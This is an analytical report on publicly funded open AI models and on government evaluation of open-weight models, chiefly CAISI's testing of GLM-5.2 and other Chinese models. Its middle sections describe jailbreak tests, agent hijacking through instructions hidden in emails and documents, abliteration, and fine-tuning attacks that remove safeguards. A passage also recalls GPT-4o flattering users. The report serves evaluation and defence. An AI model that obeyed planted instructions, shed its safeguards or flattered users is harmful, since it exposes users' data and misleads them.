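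Better evidence about everyday work comes from Liip, a digital agency in Zurich. It runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city from official documents, with one version on Apertus and another on small, cheap OpenAI models. Liip's software automatically scores each answer. *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (Liip, 2026) reports that the share of answers to real users rated as good rose from 40 per cent with the first Apertus to 59 per cent with Apertus 1.5. Over the same upgrade period, the OpenAI version's share rose from 70 to 87 per cent, so the gap narrowed only slightly.

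Some of that gap comes from parts of the chatbot other than the language model. The Apertus version uses a different, open search model to find relevant documents, and it sometimes picks old ones. When someone asked for the mayor's name, the search didn't find the right page and Apertus 1.5 declined to answer. When Liip put the same 25 users' questions to both versions, the average scores were close, at 4.92 and 5.08 out of 6, but the Apertus version was much more likely to include statements that its sources didn't support.

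Liip also found that Apertus costs about four times as much per token to run as the OpenAI model. To limit the cost, Liip gave Apertus only half as much source material with each question, which may have made its answers worse. OpenAI can spread its costs over far more customers than a small Swiss hosting company can. A government that wants city offices to use its model may have to subsidise running it as well as training it, or put more effort into small versions.

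The public developers also tested their own model, Apertus, for safety, so the results are not independent. On HarmBench, a set of requests for help with things like cybercrime and weapons, Apertus did worse than most other fully open models and about as well as the open-weight ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues didn't try to make it resist users who try to trick it past its safeguards. They reasoned that anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away, and that whoever runs the model for the public should add filters. That is a defensible choice for an open model.

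### Who uses them?

Apertus passed four million downloads on Hugging Face in its first year. One version of Llama 3.1 had more than that in a single month of 2025. Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. A company's servers can download the same file every time they restart, and a student may download a model and never open it, while one download can serve thousands of people through a website.

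Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, gave Ibrahim more informative numbers. He knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 modified versions. He acknowledged that it remains unclear how much of the model's potential turns into use and value. His count leaves out anyone who runs the model without telling him, and a deployment can be anything from a weekend experiment to a service that a government office depends on.

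The strongest example is the canton of Ticino, which is moving the automatic translation of its administrative documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages, and officials don't want to send those papers to a foreign company. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of debates in the cantonal parliament and find politicians who have changed their positions, according to CSCS. AI Singapore, a public research programme, used Apertus as the base for one of its models for Southeast Asian languages because researchers could find out exactly what data the Swiss team had used. For Ticino's translation work, the weights alone might have been enough.

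Other users are themselves trying to build a public alternative to commercial AI. Current AI, an organisation that aims to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years, ran its first chatbot prototype on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Ordinary commercial adoption is harder to find. Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for translation and sensitive documents, though it earns money from such projects. Liip, which gave the model one of its most thorough public trials, hadn't used it for any client by September 2026.

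Developers with few users also get little feedback. OpenAI can study millions of conversations to see where its models fail, while a university that publishes weights learns almost nothing about how people use them. The Apertus team has tried to fix this through Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email. Users of Proton's assistant, Lumo, can volunteer comments on its answers, and Proton will pass those comments to the researchers, as ICTjournal's *L'IA suisse Apertus s'associe à Lumo, l'assistant IA de Proton* (2026) reports.

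Download counts are even less useful for judging OLMo. OLMo 2's count is low beside Llama's, but its main users are researchers, and a single good study can justify releasing the model even if many copies go unused. A developer at Ai2 gave Linåker and colleagues an example. Outside researchers had been studying odd fragments of text that reliably make language models malfunction. They suspected that these fragments had rarely appeared in the training data, which is far easier to check when the developer has published all of it. Ai2 then used the finding to improve its later models. One developer's anecdote doesn't establish how often this happens. Finding out would require a systematic count of studies that needed the data or code as well as the weights.

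### Shared computers, data and catalogues

Some public money pays for shared resources instead of new models. In January 2024 the NSF began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which American researchers apply for computing time, data and models contributed by agencies and companies. In 2023 a federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot had no budget of that size and relied heavily on contributions, but it has supported hundreds of research projects.

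The CREATE AI Act would make the resource permanent. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), a version of the bill from 22 June 2026, would have the NSF supply computing, data, software, models, teaching materials and testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems). An organisation outside government would run the service. US-based universities, non-profits, federal agencies and small businesses with federal funding could use it. Users would get a free basic allowance, and the NSF could charge for more. This would happen only if the NSF's director decides that the pilot is a success, and the bill doesn't define success or set aside a sum of money.

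The open-source guidelines that the bill asks for would cover only what the government develops to administer the service, such as the software behind its website, and not the models that researchers train with it. A professor could train a model on public computers for a year and keep the weights private. NAIRR would give more people the means to build and study models, which is valuable, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone publishes one. Congress could change that by attaching a licence condition to large grants of computing time.

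The bill also asks NIST, the standards agency that houses the government's model testers at CAISI, to support NAIRR where practicable. NIST would then help provide models to researchers. That could be useful, since the testers have computers and datasets that researchers want, but it would bring sharing and testing closer together inside one agency.

In March 2025 India launched AIKosh, a public website where researchers and companies can find datasets, models and tools, many of them from Indian government departments. The national AI programme behind it has a five-year budget of about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.2 billion), including about 200 crore ($24 million) for the data platform. In December 2025 the government reported more than 5,500 datasets, 251 models, 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, an average of fewer than five downloads per item.

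The average may understate the catalogue's value, because a few popular datasets could justify it even if most items are rarely used. On Hugging Face, 1 per cent of the models account for 99 per cent of the downloads, according to research that Linåker and colleagues cite. But the Indian figures don't show which datasets people downloaded or what they built with them. Licences also differ from item to item, and a dataset licensed only for research is worth little to a start-up. India could learn more by surveying the 11,000 registered users than by adding another thousand datasets.

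### Where projects get stuck

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 of these projects to find out what helps and hinders them. They started with the 250 most downloaded Hugging Face models that met their criteria, then added community projects they knew about because the list had hardly any. The final group included Meta, Ant Group, Ai2, BigScience, AI Singapore, Norway's national library and Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and two researchers checked the coding of each.

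Many of the obstacles come up before and during the main training run. Developers need months of access to computers that few organisations own. They have to plan the run in such detail that a partner who joins late can force them to change the whole experiment. They also depend on very few people. A developer of Bielik, a Polish model, said that Poland had hardly any other experts at the level of the project's team. Public supercomputers solved the problem of computer access for both BLOOM and Bielik, but governments can't fix the shortage of experts by buying more chips.

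Cleaning and labelling text takes a lot of work and earns less recognition than training a model, and copyright makes it risky to publish the result. Organisations that have done this work become reluctant to give the data away, and interviewees said that many people take data but few contribute any. Data that is shared can be put to use quickly. Within three months of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence publishing a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, outside developers had used it to train more than 130 models. This is one of the study's few direct measures of use, but it covers only data, and sharing data costs far less than training a large model.

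After the main training run, developers refine the model's behaviour mostly in private, even in open projects, because they work fast and fear giving away an advantage. Once the model is released, it is hard to maintain. Research groups often have no money to document their code or adapt it to other people's computers, and volunteers gradually leave. Grants that end on the day of release don't fund this maintenance.

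The study is a limited guide for ministries. All 14 projects had already produced something, so the interviews provide little evidence about attempts that ran out of money or never found a computer. Most projects had only one spokesperson. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which took part in the study and hosts the models. Even so, people from very different organisations described similar shortages of computing, data and skilled staff, and the Swiss experience is consistent with their accounts. Artificialy's engineers told Ibrahim that catching up would take more training runs, computing and investment, while Apertus already uses a significant share of the country's public computing for AI. Lavrovsky acknowledged that people disagree about that allocation, since training the next Apertus on Alps leaves less computing time for climate scientists and hospital researchers.

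Public programmes report their costs so differently that nobody can rank them by value for money. Some report a budget, others donate computing time, and the money often covers more than the model. The table lists the main figures.

| Programme | Public cost | What people can get | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Computing time worth about €3 million | Weights, code and much of the data; licence restricts some uses | No reliable count of deployments |
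| Apertus | Over 10 million processor hours, shared with other projects, plus university funding | Weights, checkpoints, code and scripts to rebuild the data; Apache 2.0 | Over 4 million downloads, at least 70 deployments and over 100 modified versions by September 2026 |
| OLMo | $75 million over five years, plus $77 million from Nvidia; earlier models predate this | Weights, checkpoints, code and data; Apache 2.0 for the models | About 29,000 downloads a month for one OLMo 2 version in May 2025; no full count of research use |
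| OpenEuroLLM | €20.6 million from the EU, in a total budget of €37.4 million | Small reference models so far; main models still to come | Too early to measure for the main models |
| NAIRR pilot | Mostly contributions from agencies and companies | Computing, data and models, on application | Hundreds of research projects; no count of the open models that resulted |
| AIKosh | About $24 million set aside for the data platform | Over 5,500 datasets and 251 models, under various licences | 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025; no measure of what people built |

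## What can a state evaluation find out about an open-weight model?

Testing a model produces only information, whereas funding one such as Apertus or OLMo produces files that people can download and use. Money spent on testing is therefore well spent only if the testers learn something that developers and users didn't already know. CAISI, the American testing centre, has published enough about its work on Chinese open-weight models for outsiders to judge whether it has done so. Its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, covers most of what such a centre does.

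### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's engineers downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran them on the centre's cloud servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). They didn't need Z.ai's permission, and the company couldn't see their questions because they never used its service. They ran a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely, since Z.ai seems to give its customers the same version. A faulty installation can lower a model's scores, so the engineers repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results, and reproduced its scores.

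CAISI compared GLM-5.2 mainly with three closed American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. To measure ability, it tested versions of these three without their outer filters, so that blocked answers wouldn't lower their scores. All the models kept the safeguards their developers trained into the weights. The table gives the scores, in per cent, on seven of the nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The other two are maths contests with similar results.

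| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known software flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
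| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve school maths contest problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The four models scored about the same in maths but differed widely in programming and hacking. ExploitBench, a hacking test, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and builds the most powerful attack it can. Its score depends on how many milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker wants.

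Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's own private test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 per cent in an earlier evaluation. CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the weights were released, and published it nine days later.

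### Safeguards and hijacking

For the safeguard tests, CAISI turned the American models' filters back on, to match what the public gets. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, because someone who runs the weights on their own server gets none. It then sent each model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking. It repeated the requests using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

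But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build working attacks. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with hacking when a request isn't openly malicious. A criminal has no reason to announce a malicious purpose, so the ten tasks are better evidence about misuse than the 30 requests. However, security researchers also build such attacks to find out which flaws are urgent, and a model that always refused would be less useful to them.

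GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answer was correct. A fluent but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure, so the result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could help somebody make a weapon.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 as an agent, meaning a model that can read someone's email, open files and take actions for them. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attacker hiding instructions in material the agent will read, to try to make it do something harmful, such as sending out private data. CAISI planted such attacks in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places, it used one set of scenarios to find the most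 effective of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack on another set.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Developers can train their models to resist public attacks, so CAISI also used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. In this second test, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task, hidden in one place.

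### From test scores to months

Nine percentages for each model are hard to compare, so CAISI combines them using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Suppose two pupils sit different papers. Their marks aren't directly comparable, but if other pupils have answered questions from both papers, an examiner can estimate how hard each question is and how able each pupil is. CAISI treats models as pupils and tasks as questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

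p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For GLM-5.2's overall score, those results came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. The method doesn't require every model to attempt every task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, attempted only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles, and CAISI estimated the rest of its score.

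The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap between their abilities. CAISI converts ability into points so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, a 460-point lead that multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro solves a harder task 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61 per cent of the time.

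To convert points into months, CAISI plots the models' abilities against their release dates and finds when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, then about six months old, but in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, then only about four months old. This is one way to measure the capability gap, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one.

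The formula gives each model a single ability score across all kinds of task, yet GLM-5.2 was within about two points of Opus 4.8 on all three maths contests and 19 points behind on PortBench. The lag therefore depends on the mix of tests. For V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and maths. A bank that cares mostly about hacking would want different weights, which is a good reason to publish separate hacking scores.

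Measuring an open-weight model's lag in months can also understate the difference in ability. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 46 per cent of the CTF-Archive puzzles. By 1 May, CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 71 per cent. When closed models improve that quickly, an open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

### Results for other Chinese models

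In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. GLM-5.2 did much better less than a year later, but CAISI tested it with different attacks, so the results aren't exactly comparable.

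CAISI reported in December 2025 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 40 per cent of the tasks on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the same as V3.1 and well below GPT-5's 73.5 per cent, but it slightly beat GPT-5 in one maths contest. CAISI also asked it political questions in several languages. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so an American company that tested the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

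The results on price changed too. In 2025 one American model did the same work for 35 per cent less than the best DeepSeek model. In 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Prices change too quickly for a buyer to rely on a comparison from the year before.

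### What a government can add

Any well-funded laboratory could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and run most of the same benchmarks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, acknowledges that companies already excel at testing general abilities. The case for a state evaluator therefore depends mainly on what outsiders can't easily get.

Unpublished tests may help explain why V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's evaluation than in DeepSeek's. V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. Two of the tests were unpublished, which made it much harder for a developer to train on the answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive,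 which is public. Governments also aren't alone in keeping tests private, since one of the two unpublished sets came from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The US government is adding more private tests, and in July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

CAISI also had unusual access to the closed models it used for comparison. Ordinary customers get Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with filters on, so a laboratory that tests those versions for hacking skills may measure the filters instead. CAISI received versions without the filters. It also tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had initially given only to trusted defenders. A state evaluator's special access may matter less for testing an open-weight model than for measuring how far it is behind closed models.

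Access to the weights before release would be more valuable, but CAISI doesn't seem to have had it for Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came closest. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and four days before the latest planned date for releasing its weights. They could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model. CAISI based its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. The results were still useful as an early warning. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 for GLM-5.2, but unlike the strongest models it never managed to run code of its choice.

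Classified knowledge is the hardest advantage for outsiders to match. Checking a model's advice on a pathogen or a nuclear device takes an expert who knows the correct answer, which may be secret. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests that use such knowledge with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. CAISI has already built some private benchmarks with other federal agencies, but its published work on GLM-5.2 shows little of this advantage. Seven of the nine ability benchmarks covered software, science and maths, where IFP thinks companies already do well. To justify the cost of a state evaluator, the government should spend more of the money on questions that only people with security clearances can grade.

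But officials may then keep the answers secret too, and a hospital can't act on a danger that only the National Security Agency knows about. In a June letter to the White House, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) supported the classified testing of hacking skills that President Trump had just ordered, but asked officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

### What the tests can miss

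A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failure doesn't rule it out. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The model reached step 17 on average, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was one in ten, testers who ran only three attempts would have seen no complete attack about 73 per cent of the time.

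More money or a better method can also raise a score. CAISI limited how much text each model could read and write on a task, and an attacker may be willing to pay for more. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10 per cent higher when CAISI gave it the answer format that Z.ai recommends. IFP adds that testers need to try different scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and read long records of the model's work to see why it failed. CAISI used a standard scaffold for most of these tests.

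The safeguard results have a similar limit. CAISI used only prompts to try to get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. It didn't use abliteration, a technique that changes the weights to stop a model from refusing, although it warned that people who run the model themselves can do so. Its results therefore understate how easy misuse is for someone who can edit the model.

High scores can also exaggerate the danger. In the simulated network, nobody defended the computers and setting off alarms carried no penalty. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location, whereas a real attacker often has to find it. None of the GLM-5.2 tests compared people with and without the model, the most direct way to measure its marginal risk. CAISI, which the administration has since renamed CAISSI, has drafted guidance on measuring this kind of "uplift" and is taking public comments until February 2027, according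 to NIST.

A buyer might also want to know whether a model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. IFP describes detecting backdoors as an unsolved research problem, and CAISI did not report testing GLM-5.2 for them. So even if a state evaluation finds nothing suspicious, a power company can't yet be sure that the model has no backdoors.

### Secret tests and national interest

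Eric Hartford, who makes open models without safeguards, published the angriest criticism of CAISI's 2025 work on DeepSeek. His main complaint in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is that the evaluation was industrial policy presented as science. He also objects that outsiders can't check the private benchmarks, that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias, and that it left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He points out that someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends no data to China.

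Some of this criticism is unfair, because CAISI did include an open-weight American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. But one model is weak evidence of whether the weaknesses are specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. The objection to private benchmarks is stronger, but publishing them would let developers train on the answers. CAISI could reduce the problem by showing the questions to outside auditors in confidence and publishing sets it no longer uses. Anyone with enough computing power can already check much of the GLM-5.2 evaluation, because only one of the nine ability benchmarks, PortBench, was private. But CAISI keeps its hijacking test and its sets of hacking and biology requests private.

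CAISI's closest thing to a reply is a disclaimer in its DeepSeek evaluation. According to MeriTalk, the disclaimer cautions that the measurements have known "methodological limitations" and that the results don't establish any model's general superiority. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, ignored that caution when he announced the results. He said the results made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

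CAISI's listed priorities include encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026). An agency with both jobs has a motive to find fault with Chinese models. Its published results don't suggest that it invents faults, since they include V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The greater risk is that officials will be selective about what they test and publish. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

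That can't be literally true, because CAISI published its work on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on 17 September. But all three assessments are about Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. If officials publish the faults of foreign models and keep those of American ones private, the public gets a distorted picture even when every number is correct.

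Political control has also become more direct. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. Critics told ABC News that the move could lead officials to alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others thought it might bring CAISI more influence and money.

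### Budgets and staff

CAISI has little money. IFP puts its working budget at about $15 million a year, including a temporary loan from a federal technology fund. The National Science Foundation's grant for OLMo alone comes to the same amount per year. NIST requests $27 million for CAISI in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, an $11 million base plus $16 million in new money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the total as $28 million. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had already told Congress in January that CAISI could use more resources.

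NIST's whole AI programme, which includes CAISI, has 93 posts, and the budget increase NIST has requested would pay for 34 more. NIST doesn't give a separate staff count for CAISI in the request. The new evaluation scientists would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, far less than Lockwood thinks the government would need to pay leading AI engineers. NIST expects to publish eight evaluations of leading models in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

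UK AISI is much larger than CAISI, though the comparisons come from journalists. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. ABC News reports that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two ratios are compatible because ABC News leaves out the loan, and both imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year on UK AISI.

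IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. It expects much of the engineering work to come early, because a finished test can run for years before it needs a major update. But tests may need major updates sooner than IFP expects. All four models in the table scored 95 per cent or more on every maths contest CAISI gave them, so CAISI can no longer use those contests to tell the best models apart.

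## Can outside scrutiny of open models replace state evaluation?

If private laboratories and universities would test models like GLM-5.2 as well as CAISI does, the United States could spend CAISI's budget on something else. The argument for leaving the job to them has four steps:

1. Once a model's weights, code and data are public, anyone can test it.
2. Many people will.
3. Their findings will be accurate, public and early enough to be useful.
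4. So the state doesn't need to test open models itself.

The case for outside scrutiny comes from open-source software, where programmers say that bugs are easy to find and fix when enough people look at the code. In their July open letter, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies apply this to AI, arguing that a broad community can examine, test and strengthen open models. The European Open Source AI Index warns that the comparison with software is complicated, because people disagree about what a model's "source" is. Programmers can usually fix a bug by reading and rewriting the faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so people have to find a model's faults mostly by experiment, which costs money.

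The argument also applies only to open models. The most capable models are closed, so outsiders can't download them as they can Qwen or OLMo.

### What weights, code and data let outsiders test

A researcher who has a model's weights can repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later, which customers of a closed model can't count on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Those testers did useful work on a closed model, but anyone who wanted to study the faulty version afterwards depended on OpenAI for access.

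The weights also let researchers look inside a model or retrain it. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, examined how scientists use models in their papers. It found that most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings needed the weights, while researchers with closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. Independent groups began safety research on DeepSeek's R1 once its weights were released, when it was close to the best models available.

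A graduate student can thoroughly test a small open model, but she needs a wealthy sponsor to do the same for the largest ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to HAI, Stanford's AI institute. At one byte per weight, just loading the model would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 processors, and fine-tuning usually takes more.

Code and data let outsiders check what a developer says about training. Several large companies say they remove harmful material from their training data, but none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how it measured success. Someone with the data can search it for weapons instructions, private addresses or exam questions. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that might one day let a company show that it excluded certain text without revealing the rest of its data, but these proofs currently require far too much computing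 for a large model.

Searching a model's training data can find relevant text, but only retraining the model without that text can show what the model learned from it.

### An experiment on the training data

EleutherAI, the non-profit behind Pythia, ran such an experiment with UK AISI. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tests whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology is harder to misuse than one trained on such text and then trained to refuse questions about it.

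The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design as one of the Pythia models. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were higher-quality and more specialised text. One model was trained on all the text, and the others on filtered versions. For the filter, the researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3 to list key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms and kept the roughly 91 per cent that had few or none. In the full version of the filter, the researchers used a small language model that they had trained on expert-labelled examples to choose which of the remaining documents to delete.

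The strictest version skipped the second check and deleted every document the program had flagged. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in the final stage, including a good deal of harmless biology. Even with the second check, filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Its questions cover harmless facts that tend to accompany dangerous knowledge, so that researchers can share them publicly. A model can beat chance on the test without knowing the subject, because always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version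 the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. The models resisted throughout, whereas other researchers had typically broken earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning did not weaken the filtered models' resistance either. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that developers add after training by scrambling the model's internal processing of harmful topics. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could therefore accidentally remove that kind of safeguard.

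This strong result has several limits. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 to rent at $3 an hour each, so a determined attacker could afford a much bigger one. The filtered models could also answer the dangerous questions when given a passage containing the answer, as a search engine might provide. Adding circuit breaking prevented that, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The test also measures knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

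The models were also tiny. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so each model took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than 1/4,000 of the 10<sup>26</sup> that lawmakers have considered as a trigger for testing. Larger models may need stricter filtering, and nobody knows how much stricter. Casper and colleagues cite a failed attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal, but can't say which ones, because developers rarely publish how much they removed.

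O'Brien and colleagues released their models, data and code so that others could look for an explanation. They also reported a failure that a company would have had little reason to publish. When they taught some models false biology, the filtered models' scores on the test often rose.

*Deep Ignorance* shows what open data makes possible, and people who want to rely on outside scrutiny can fairly cite it. But the state's own evaluators did much of the work, in public and alongside a non-profit. Seven of the paper's ten authors listed UK AISI as an employer or affiliation.

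### Who does the testing?

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 per cent of 2026 papers on language models that used only one family of models chose an open-weight family. Most of these researchers were presumably using the model as a tool to study some other question, so the number who looked for dangers is smaller. Alibaba's Qwen alone made up half of the open-weight choices, while gpt-oss appeared in 0.7 per cent of the papers. Many other open models get almost no attention, and a criminal could pick one that nobody has examined.

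Outsiders sometimes test models on a large scale, and some of their work would meet a government evaluator's standards. Engineers at the University of Waterloo worked with FAR.AI, a non-profit, on a tool for tampering with models. It could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried it on, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). In October the research group Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks on the Firefox browser before users had received the update, according to its *Open-weight models*.

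But outside scrutiny is voluntary. Hugging Face hosts so many models that it struggles to find even those that break its own rules. Casper and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to develop safeguards for open models, and that researchers also have little to gain from building them, since anyone with enough time and data can undo them.

Some researchers also face legal risk. Some developers of open models don't reliably promise to leave good-faith testers alone, and a few put legal or technical obstacles in their way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommended legal protection for such testers, known as "safe harbours". Open weights reduce the problem, because a developer can't cut off access to a file that a researcher already has, but it can still threaten her over the licence.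 Safe harbours would cost very little, and a government that hopes to rely on outside testers should offer this protection before it offers grants.

### Are the tests good enough?

Most methods of testing models come from companies that sell closed ones. These companies can watch how customers use a model, block dangerous answers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, so it makes sense for them to test the version they sell. An open-weight model has no fixed final form, because other people can fine-tune the weights, delete some of them, merge them with another model's or insert a backdoor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers have to consider the whole range of versions that others might make. According to the framework, a necessary step before release is a worst-case test, in which the tester fine-tunes the model to be as dangerous as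 possible.

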